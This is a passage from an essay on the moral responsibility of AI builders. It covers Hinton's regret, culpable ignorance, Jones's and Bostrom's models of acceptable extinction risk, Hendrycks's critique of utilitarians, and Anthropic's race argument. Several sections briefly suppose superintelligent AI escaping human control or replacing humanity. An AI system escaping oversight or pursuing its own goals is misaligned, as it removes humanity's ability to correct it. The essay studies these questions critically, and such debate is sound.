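His own figures make the second defence look doubtful. He told Zhao that perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on such ideas twenty to forty years ago. If a hundred equally productive people need forty years to do something, losing one of them delays it by nearly five months, and Hinton contributed more than most of the group. As a student, Yann LeCun read a 1983 paper by Hinton and a colleague and, he recalls, decided that they were the only people in the world who understood the need for learning algorithms. The real delay might still have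 been short, because neural networks could not do much until computers became far more powerful, but "a week or two" sounds too modest.

Hinton has become gloomier since then, though his view of his own conduct has hardly changed. In January 2026 he told the BBC that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something so dangerous, which people weren't taking seriously enough. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* reports that he still said he would make the same decisions again. In late 2026 he told the *Guardian* that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He had said much the same three years earlier in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, where he compared AI to fossil fuels. He can consistently believe this and still stand by his decisions, because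 an invention can leave the world worse off even if its inventor did nothing wrong.

His advice to everyone else has changed more. In May 2023 he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023), and wanted the work to continue with comparable resources spent on safety. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) reports that he had joined the call to slow down by September 2026. He has also told CNN that it would be "foolish" to keep developing AI before we understand how to live with it.

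### Sending him back with what he knows now

When Hinton says he would do the same again with the same knowledge, he is almost certainly right, because someone with the same beliefs and reasons will usually make the same choice. A nurse who injected poison from a mislabelled vial would also do it again with the same knowledge. Hinton's answer shows that he acted on his own judgement, which is somewhat to his credit, but it doesn't show whether he should have known more.

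The time traveller who could kill baby Hitler remembers the war. To be in the same position, Hinton would have to return to Edinburgh in 1972, when he was starting his graduate work, with his memories of 2026. According to an unsigned Stellar Moments summary of the BBC interview, he would not undo the development of AI if he could, because it would have happened without him. That may be a fair reply for the young Hinton, but it is a poor one for a Hinton who had travelled back, because nobody could replace a researcher with fifty years of foresight.

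He would find it hard to use that foresight well. Most AI researchers in the 1970s thought neural networks were a dead end. To persuade them that the networks were dangerous, he would first have to persuade them that the networks would work, and few things he could tell them would speed up the technology more. He could change fields, but if he is right about the week or two, that would achieve almost nothing. He would probably do the most good by spending those fifty years on how to control such machines, which fits the one wish he has stated about his own past, that he had thought about safety earlier.

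### When not knowing is a fault

Hinton's definition of guilty regret covers only people who knew they were doing wrong, so it leaves out people who didn't know but should have. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and he doubts it is safe, but repairs are expensive, so he convinces himself that it is. He watches it leave without worry, and collects the insurance when it sinks. He sincerely believed the ship was safe, but Clifford thought him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to believe it.

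Philosophers call this *culpable ignorance*. In 1983, Holly Smith separated the harmful act from an earlier failure to find something out. One of her examples is a doctor who injures a baby with a treatment he would have known was harmful if he had kept up with his journals. He is doing his best when he gives the treatment, so if he is to blame, the blame must start with his failure to read the journals. Gideon Rosen has argued that this makes blame rare, because the doctor is at fault for not reading only if he knew at the time that he ought to read, and most people who neglect something don't think about it. But if Rosen is right, the less a person thinks about others' safety, the harder he is to blame, and few of us would accept that conclusion about a doctor.

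Whether Hinton should have known depends partly on what others had already said. Alan Turing, who laid much of the foundation of computer science, said on BBC radio in 1951 that if machines could think, they might think better than we do. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people would ever need to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

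All three warnings were available before Hinton started, but they gave him little reason to stop. Turing thought the danger might be up to a thousand years away. Good thought that such a machine would probably exist before 2000. As that date approached with no such machine in sight, researchers had some excuse for discounting the rest of what he wrote. The networks of the 1980s could do very little, and even Hinton underestimated them. When he reviewed a master's thesis by Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with him, he commented that Bengio's network ought not to work. Robert Wright, a journalist who interviewed Hinton in 1983, doubts that anyone then grasped where the approach would lead (Wright 2026). Hinton's ignorance during those decades seems quite innocent.

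By 2015 it is much harder to call Hinton ignorant. Neural networks had begun to beat every rival method at recognising images and speech. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about how superintelligent machines might escape our control, and many prominent researchers had signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI beneficial. That year a reporter heard Hinton talking to Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and that political systems would "use it to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton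 said less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

This is difficult to reconcile with his later statement that he was not very aware of the risks. In 2015 he expected governments to misuse AI, and he doubted that anyone could control it. He wrongly thought the danger was more than fifty years away. He could reasonably feel less urgency for that reason, and he has told interviewers that there seemed to be plenty of time. But having plenty of time is a good reason to start on safety early, before anyone is in a hurry. He also didn't think misuse was far off, since he told Bostrom that agencies like America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. When he left Google eight years later, he stressed the danger from bad actors to the *Times*.

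We shouldn't read too much into a brief conversation at the end of a conference, and he may have been half joking. He also spent his last few years at Google mostly on chips that imitate the brain, which today's AI doesn't use, so that work may have added little to the danger. Even so, ignorance is a much better defence of his work before 2012 than of his work after 2015.

Hinton explained such ignorance to Fortune (2025) by saying that researchers work on problems that make them curious and don't begin by asking about the future of humanity. This is surely true, and Rotblat met the same curiosity at Los Alamos. But it doesn't excuse them for not asking, just as a landlord isn't excused for a gas leak because he never wondered whether his boiler was safe.

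### Blame and luck

As a student at Cambridge, Hinton often visited the office of Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, and they talked about minds and computers. A few years later, in 1976, Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers on what Williams named *moral luck*. Suppose two lorry drivers skip the same brake check. One gets home safely. A child runs into the road in front of the other, his brakes fail, and he kills her. Most people blame the second driver far more, although the two were equally careless and neither could control where the child ran. We tend to think people should answer only for what they control, but we also let results change how much we blame them.

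Nobody yet knows how Hinton's work will turn out. If AI cures cancer, people will honour him for the same papers that would make him infamous after a catastrophe. Luck also affects which researchers are asked about regret. Most of his rivals in the 1970s tried to make machines intelligent by writing down facts and rules for them. They wanted thinking machines as much as he did, and there is little sign that they worried more about the dangers. Being wrong about the science did not make them better people, but because their approach failed, no journalist asks them whether they regret it.

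Blame should depend on what someone believed, not on how things turned out, as with the nephew who put sugar in his aunt's tea. Clifford said that his shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Someone building AI now who accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe will probably not cause one, and he will then be tempted to say that events have proved him right.

Results do change what a person owes afterwards. Williams described a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that his passenger doesn't, which Williams called *agent-regret*. We would tell the driver he isn't to blame, but we would think less of him if he agreed too quickly. Neither of Hinton's two kinds of regret obviously covers this feeling, which involves no guilt but is more personal than wishing events had gone differently. Hinton seemed to describe something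 close to it when he told the BBC that he was sad to have put his life into AI.

### Starting now, with the warnings in hand

If things go badly, a researcher who joins a frontier lab today won't be able to use Hinton's first defence, that he wasn't very aware of the risks. Even if the researcher has never read Turing or Good, he has heard of Hinton's warnings.

He may still think the warnings are mistaken, as LeCun does. That is a respectable position for someone who has studied the arguments, but others can ask how carefully he judged the evidence. He can't plead ignorance merely because the experts disagree, since their disagreement is itself a warning.

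Someone who pleads ignorance is only offering an excuse, since he admits that the act may have been bad and asks us not to hold it against him. The new researcher needs a justification, a reason to think the work is right despite the danger.

Hinton advises young researchers to work on safety. But he also told Zhao that, purely as a matter of intellectual curiosity, it would be "exciting" to look for another idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such an idea would probably bring superintelligence closer, and in the same interview he worried that it was already coming too fast.

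Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a popular online book about neural networks, reacted differently to much the same evidence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he says that much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, and that he began to doubt that this work was wise in the second half of the decade. He calls this a personal crisis, at times gut-wrenching, because science was a core part of who he was. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book offline, but thought these steps were short-sighted until he had studied the problem properly. The essay is part of that study.

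Nielsen's example shows that a researcher could ask the question in those years, before ChatGPT. He had less to regret than Hinton, since he had mainly explained other people's discoveries, and removing his textbook from the internet would have stopped hardly anyone from learning the subject. AI was no longer his main work when his doubts began, so he was not adding to the danger while he thought, even if studying a problem can be a comfortable way to put off acting on it.

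Nielsen's essay also bears on how specific a warning must be before a researcher should heed it. Szilárd and Einstein could tell Roosevelt which materials would split and how that would lead to an explosion. Nielsen argues that nobody can give a similar account of how a superintelligence would kill us, because it wouldn't take a superintelligence to discover any method we can already describe. A researcher who waits for a full description before worrying may therefore not get one in time. Nielsen's own worry, however, is too broad. It has spread to all his technical projects, and doubt about all of science can't help anyone choose between building a frontier model and designing a better hearing aid.

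### Does warning people make up for it?

Hinton thinks his past work obliges him to act now. In a 2026 documentary, he says he feels a duty and must use his reputation for this cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. He is right that a duty can exist without guilt. If a farmer lights a bonfire with every proper precaution and a freak wind carries it into his neighbour's barn, he has done nothing wrong, but he should be the first to call the fire brigade, and he should use a hose if he owns one.

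What Hinton owes therefore depends on what he can do. He is 78 and says he is too old for research, but people listen to him because of the work he now worries about. In 2023 he told WNYC Studios that he had no advice and was "just warning". He now wants an independent agency, like the one that approves drugs in the United States, to make companies show that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He has also suggested that countries set up research institutes to share methods of making AI not want to take control, without revealing how their best systems work.

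This is much more than most retired scientists do, though he could have started sooner. By 2015 he already expected governments to use AI to terrorize people and doubted that anyone could control it. If he had said so publicly and often as one of Google's best-known researchers, more people might have begun working on safety while there was time. He would also have risked more than he did at 75, when he was leaving anyway.

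People who are still building the technology can't fulfil this duty just by warning about it, however forcefully, unless they can also explain how their continued work will help prevent a catastrophe.

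## Calculations that weigh AI's benefits against extinction

A builder can argue that AI's benefits are worth the risk without claiming that his work makes a catastrophe less likely. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), calculated how large a risk of extinction the benefits could justify for society as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), did the same for the people now alive.

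### The simplest gamble

Suppose a woman expects to live *L* more years if nobody builds superintelligence. If someone builds it, she will live *M* more years if all goes well and die at once if it goes badly. If the probability of death is *p*, her expected remaining lifespan is (1 − *p*) × *M*, which is more than *L* when *p* is below 1 − *L*/*M*.

If she has forty years left and success would give her eighty, the limit is 1 − 40/80, or 50%. If success would give her sixty, the limit is about 33%, and if it would give her 1,400, it is about 97%. The limit depends mostly on how long people would live if all went well, which nobody knows.

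The formula also counts every year of life equally, though most people don't value them that way. At a 50% risk of death, the woman is choosing between the forty years she has and a coin toss that will either double them or kill her today. According to the formula, she should be indifferent, but Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept that bet.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones, who teaches at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times as fast as America's has grown over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also carries some chance of killing everyone. He asks how long a planner should use it to maximize the population's expected welfare. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, and that any survivors enjoy their new income forever.

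The planner needs a value for a year of life, which Jones puts at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If one more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone, it is worth having as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below *g*/*δ*. If *g* is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is ten, so the planner should start using the AI and stop when the value of a year of life has risen from six to ten. If the risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is five, which is less than six, so she should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so whether the planner uses the AI at all can depend on an arbitrary choice between them.

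The dollar value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. Economists use a number called *γ* (gamma) to measure how fast extra income loses its value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that the planner should use the AI for forty years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction over that time.

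When *γ* is 2, each doubling of income adds half as much welfare as the one before. With Jones's figures, a person's welfare is 6 units today. It would be 6.5 if her income doubled and 6.75 if it doubled again, but it could never exceed 7. In this case the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

Jones's second model is closer to the choice people usually have in mind when they argue about superintelligence. Society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and everyone dies immediately if it goes wrong. Without the AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With it, incomes either grow by 10% a year or become unlimited at once, and people may also live twice as long. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it, which is the simple formula with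 welfare in place of years.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Unlimited income, same lifespan | Unlimited income, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2, unlimited income would raise a person's welfare only from 6 to 7, so someone whose income would otherwise stay the same should accept at most a one in seven chance of death for it. But people would also get richer without AI, which in Jones's model halves what they stand to gain and lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

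The value of longer life isn't limited in this way. An extra year of life is the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 2 and AI brings 10% growth, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also doubles lifespans.

Jones finds the results for a *γ* of 1 or less unappealing, because they imply that unlimited income would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. He notes that much of economics assumes a higher value. If *γ* is above 1, a builder who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can't justify taking that risk by promising prosperity alone. The builder also needs good reason to think AI will make people live much longer.

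### Bostrom on surgery

Bostrom's argument centres on longer life. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill him than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore rejects the idea that we are safe if we don't build it.

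He takes what he calls a *person-affecting* perspective, which considers only people who already exist. He assumes they have forty years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year and the average person would live for about another 1,400 years, which gives the limit of 97%. The limit rises further if those years are also better. If success gave people only sixty more years but made each of them twice as good, the limit would be 67% instead of 33%.

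In the discussion below a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The limit depends heavily on how much people care about distant years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, one of the rates Bostrom uses in his later models, the same forty and 1,400 years give a limit of about 44%. This seems more realistic than 97%, since hardly anyone makes plans for the year 3000, but it is still very high.

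Bostrom then asks when to launch. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. It is worth waiting another year as long as the fall in risk saves more people than die during the wait. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, *p*₀ the initial risk and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, the best time to launch is

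*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if that comes to less than zero. The table gives some of his results, before he adds any discount for distant years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

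The formula gives the longest waits when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting gains little if research makes almost no progress, while a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. The top of Amodei's range is 25%. If we read that as a risk of extinction and assume it falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of just under three years.

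In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then test it directly. He finds that the best plan is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

### Why 97% looks like a mistake

Many readers suspected a mistake in the calculation when they saw the claim that a 97% chance of killing everyone could be a good bet. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström called the acceleration of AI that he thought Bostrom was arguing for "abhorrent".

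One reader of the forum copy criticized the bet by comparing it to killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could each have 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would rise by the same amount as in Bostrom's case, but almost everyone would think this monstrous. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is in one way worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive to continue the species, whereas the 3% could have children.

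Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were the same. The first reply describes the simple model fairly, but according to the paper's abstract, even high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting", which is a stronger claim than one about averages. The second reply would help defend a government that merely failed to ban AI. It is a weaker defense for a company that launches a system it thinks will probably kill everyone, because the company does more than allow the technology to progress.

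A defender can say that our intuitions about such bets come from a world in which nobody lives much past a hundred. Forty years is about the same fraction of 1,400 years as one month is of three years. A dying man with a month left might reasonably accept an operation that kills 97 patients out of 100 but gives the survivors three more years.

I think this explains why the bet isn't absurd for everybody, but the formula counts every additional year as equally valuable. The dying man risks a month in a hospital bed, while a woman with forty years left risks most of what people want from life, such as seeing her children grow up. Another thirteen centuries may not be worth 34 times as much to her. Bostrom's later models allow for this by making additional years less valuable, though only slightly. With that adjustment, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after success, the model justifies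 waiting more than eight years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after us, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out of his calculation. Under his simple formula, an earlier generation that found a potion with a 3% chance of granting 1,400 years of life and a 97% chance of ending humanity should have drunk it, and we would then probably not exist.

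In Jones's model, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the risk worth taking for the sake of wealth, toward zero. But if AI also lengthens life, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk. With *γ* at 2 and very little discounting, it reaches 91%, because every future generation would live longer too. The rise comes partly from his assumption that birth rates stay the same while death rates fall, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, a planner who wanted the largest total welfare would accept a risk of up to 50% to double the lifespan. Much of the benefit in these calculations is longer lives for future people, but later generations could still have those if we took a century longer to make the technology safe.

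Defenders of the person-affecting view say that most people don't care very much about distant generations. They point to falling birth rates around the world and to governments borrowing money that future generations will have to repay. One critic of the paper imagined telling a politician that everyone had become infertile, but that all those now alive would lead happy lives until they died. The critic thought she would surely call it a disaster, although it would harm nobody's health or lifespan. Bostrom answered that "benefit currently existing citizens" is still a better description of what governments do than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. The critic agreed that governments care less about future people, but said that this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

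Even a little concern for future people makes a large difference, so we don't need to decide exactly how much they matter. Another reader of the forum copy reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch moved from eight months from now to eleven years from now. By then, on the same assumptions, the risk of extinction would have dropped to about 6%, and people now alive could still expect to live about a thousand more years.

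Bostrom doesn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be one part of a more complicated view and is worth working out separately. In a 2003 paper, he showed that the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, could justify very long delays if they made extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studies the choice from humanity's point of view and considers risks of a few per cent, which are much lower than 97% but not trivial. Binder was surprised how easily such risks could be a rational gamble, because superintelligence might also remove other dangers.

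### Waiting instead of refusing

The simple formula compares launching now with never launching. If waiting would bring the same benefits at a lower risk, launching now may be foolish even if it is better than never launching. Jones says at the end of his paper that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, and the new version showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

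Bostrom considers delay, but his model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that people have an average of forty years left. With 8.2 billion people alive, this implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. By his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, because deaths are concentrated among the old, who are a minority of the population.

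This matters a good deal for his eight-month wait. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth in a year, waiting that year reduces it by two percentage points, which saves an expected 164 million lives. People who die during the wait lose their chance of a longer life, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway. With his death rate, waiting loses the equivalent of 164 million lives, the same number it saves. With the real death rate, the loss is about 50 million. The advantage of waiting would shrink as the risk fell and the people now alive grew older, but it would still justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

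Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armies, or the work might move to less careful countries. Computers would keep improving, so progress might be dangerously sudden when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and people who might have lived for centuries would die at the usual age. These are serious risks, and he is right that nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

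Most of these dangers come from pausing badly or for too long. They are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't excuse a company from taking precautions within its own power. Bostrom thinks a leading developer would avoid many of the problems on his list if it used up its lead on extra safety work.

People might also gain some of the extra years without superintelligence, and several readers complained that Bostrom had neglected this. He does model a sudden drop in death rates that comes about without superintelligence, and finds that it makes longer waits worthwhile, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, we would have less to gain from building superintelligence and more to lose if it went wrong.

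### People who never agreed

A surgeon who thinks an operation would double a patient's life expectancy still has to ask her. If he operates without asking, he has wronged her even if she recovers. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this objection on the forum, saying that Bostrom's comparison left out the patient's wishes and let a utilitarian planner decide when to operate.

Bostrom answered that the patient in his surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can work out what is in people's interests without claiming the right to choose for them. This is a good defence of publishing the calculation, but not of using it to justify building superintelligence without people's consent.

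A builder may reply that nobody could get the consent of all eight billion people, and that we already accept small risks, such as the danger from other people's driving, without asking everyone. A risk of three in a million, the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton, might count as small, but a risk of 10% clearly would not. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that we may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian, for example, is endangered by traffic, but she can drive too, and she benefits from the ambulances and delivery vans that use the roads.

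AI might meet that condition if everyone shared in the benefits, but Bostrom's averages don't show that everyone would. A reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average person's life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest risk that the simple formula allows would drop from 97% to about one in 80,000. The right limit for everyone else would be zero, because they would gain nothing.

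The builder's best reply is that refusing to build also imposes something on people without their consent. A woman of 85 might want to take the chance, and a ban would deny it to her. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and Jones likewise finds that people with low incomes should accept more risk than rich people. Comfortable critics of AI should take this complaint seriously. But leaving the woman without a treatment that nobody has yet invented is different from exposing her neighbours to death to provide it. She has a claim, perhaps a strong one, to other people's help, but not to help that puts everyone else's life at risk.

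People who disagree about a risk they all have to share need some way of deciding together. Elections and treaties are imperfect, but a majority vote at least gives the people exposed to the risk a say. Bostrom expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. He may be right, but a person who helps to bypass a more legitimate process can't use its absence as an excuse.

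### One patient and eight billion

Even if a gamble is fair for one person, it may not be fair for a company to take it on everyone's behalf. Suppose success would give everybody twenty extra years. Under the simple formula, a woman of 85 with six years left could accept up to a 77% chance of death, because success would give her 26 years. A child with 75 years left could accept only up to 21%. A 50% risk would therefore be worth taking for the woman but very bad for the child, and a company that launched superintelligence would expose them both to it.

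It also matters that everyone would share the same fate. If eight billion people each had a separate operation with a 10% risk of death, about 800 million would die and the rest would survive. A single launch with a 10% risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but it could leave nobody alive. In Jones's model, these are equally bad because each person faces the same chance of dying, though he notes that many people think extinction is worse. They have a good reason even if they don't care about future generations, because much of what people do with their lives, like raising children or writing books, depends on someone surviving them.

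The risk of dying along with everyone else doesn't give AI builders the same interests as other people, though they sometimes cite it as a reason to trust their judgement. It would stop them from launching a system they expected to kill them, but they also stand to gain money and fame if the launch goes well. Binder argues that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be best for humanity, because someone who doesn't care what happens after his death has less to lose from extinction. A 60-year-old executive who hopes to live for centuries may be sincere about sharing the danger and still launch much earlier than would be best for his grandchildren.

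### Dan Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

Jones and Bostrom treat human extinction as a loss, but someone might think it acceptable, or even good, if happy machines replaced us. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, claims in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that this view has become a danger inside AI companies.

He is arguing against total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, whoever has it. If AI systems could feel pleasure, and could produce more of it than humans from the same amount of energy, the theory might imply that we should give them all our resources. Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman have discussed such beings and described a compromise in which they receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks fears that a utilitarian who had to choose between human survival and a universe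 of happy machines would choose the machines. He imagines the public voting to keep AI under human control, and employees who disagree releasing it anyway.

Some people do hold such views. Hendrycks quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that human extinction "would be OK" if we were really holding the universe back. But he classes Sutton as an *accelerationist*, someone who values intelligence and its growth above human survival, rather than as a utilitarian.

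Hendrycks's evidence about utilitarians in AI companies is weaker. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one researcher's estimate for the whole profession, but Hendrycks uses it to support a claim about the industry's leaders. His evidence about Anthropic is largely about who has lived with or married a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has many utilitarian members. People don't always share the views of their housemates or spouses. Hendrycks also concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

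Members of the movement replied in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One said that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", which is hard to reconcile with being content to let it happen. The same person complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. Another argued that even someone who wanted happy machines to inherit the universe would have to solve alignment first, because a machine that escaped our control would pursue its own goals, which might have nothing to do with happiness.

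The point about alignment shows that a utilitarian has strong reasons to fear the kind of AI disaster that most people have in mind. Bostrom reaches his limit of 97% by leaving out future people, so it doesn't come from total utilitarianism. But none of the replies answers Hendrycks completely. A utilitarian who was confident that the machines would be happy might still let them replace us, and we have no guarantee that everyone with power over AI will resist that conclusion. Hendrycks proposes that the government block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies once machines can do more of the research. This seems misguided, because it would punish people for their philosophy and drive out some who work hardest to prevent extinction. It would be better to make sure that no employee can release a dangerous system on his own authority, whatever he believes.

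### From "worth the risk" to "I may work on it"

Even if one of these calculations is right and superintelligence is worth a 20% risk of extinction, it doesn't follow that a particular engineer may help to build it. An operation can be worth the risk, but that doesn't mean any surgeon may perform it tonight, without the patient's consent, in a hospital that is cutting corners to finish before a rival hospital.

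The engineer may also do harm by speeding up the launch of a worthwhile technology. If the risk of extinction is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, launching one day earlier would save about 136,000 of the 170,000 people who would otherwise have died that day. But losing a day of safety research would add about 450,000 expected deaths. If safety research were making no progress, launching earlier would be better. An engineer who defends her job by pointing to the benefits of superintelligence therefore needs to know whether her company is using the time before launch to make the system safer, and whether her own work speeds up the launch or the safety research.

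Even if superintelligence is not worth the risk, a researcher who opposes the whole project may be right to join it, like the inspector at the riverside chemical plant. Her work would have to make the outcome less deadly without also helping superintelligence arrive sooner. She can justify joining without relying on Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, but she needs good evidence about what would happen without her.

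## Anthropic and the argument for a cautious competitor

Anthropic builds some of the world's most powerful AI models. Amodei defends this work by saying that the danger from AI is lower because the company exists. This is a form of the race argument, which also led physicists to work on the atomic bomb.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

The argument is older than Anthropic. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, the year before. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

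By November Altman had proposed some safeguards in another email, which OpenAI has published. The organization would be a non-profit, and its bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI announced its founding that December.

About five years later, Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, left with several colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic to build the same technology more carefully. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. The argument against leaving AI to Google had by then contributed to the founding of three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

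That history doesn't show that any of the founders was wrong about the company he distrusted. But Altman gave no reason in his email to think that a new lab would be safer than Google. Anthropic's argument needs to include such a reason, because a lab isn't safer just because its founders distrust a competitor.

### Anthropic's case

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he arrived at the argument for a cautious competitor. He joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on its dangers, and he kept asking himself whether he should be in the field. He came to think that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, so a careful builder can change it, whereas some people saw that chance as fixed. This is a fair criticism of any calculation about whether to accept a risk of extinction that treats its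 probability as given.

His argument works only if powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. It also concedes there that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

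Amodei also has to show that a careful company can make its rivals safer. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can copy, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. It also competes for staff, and when a recruit says he chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks him to tell the companies he turned down. After a few such messages, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

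Finally, Anthropic has to be at or near the front of AI development, which means building models that could be dangerous. Researchers can't study how a model deceives people if it is too weak to deceive anyone, and rivals pay more attention to a company that might beat them. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

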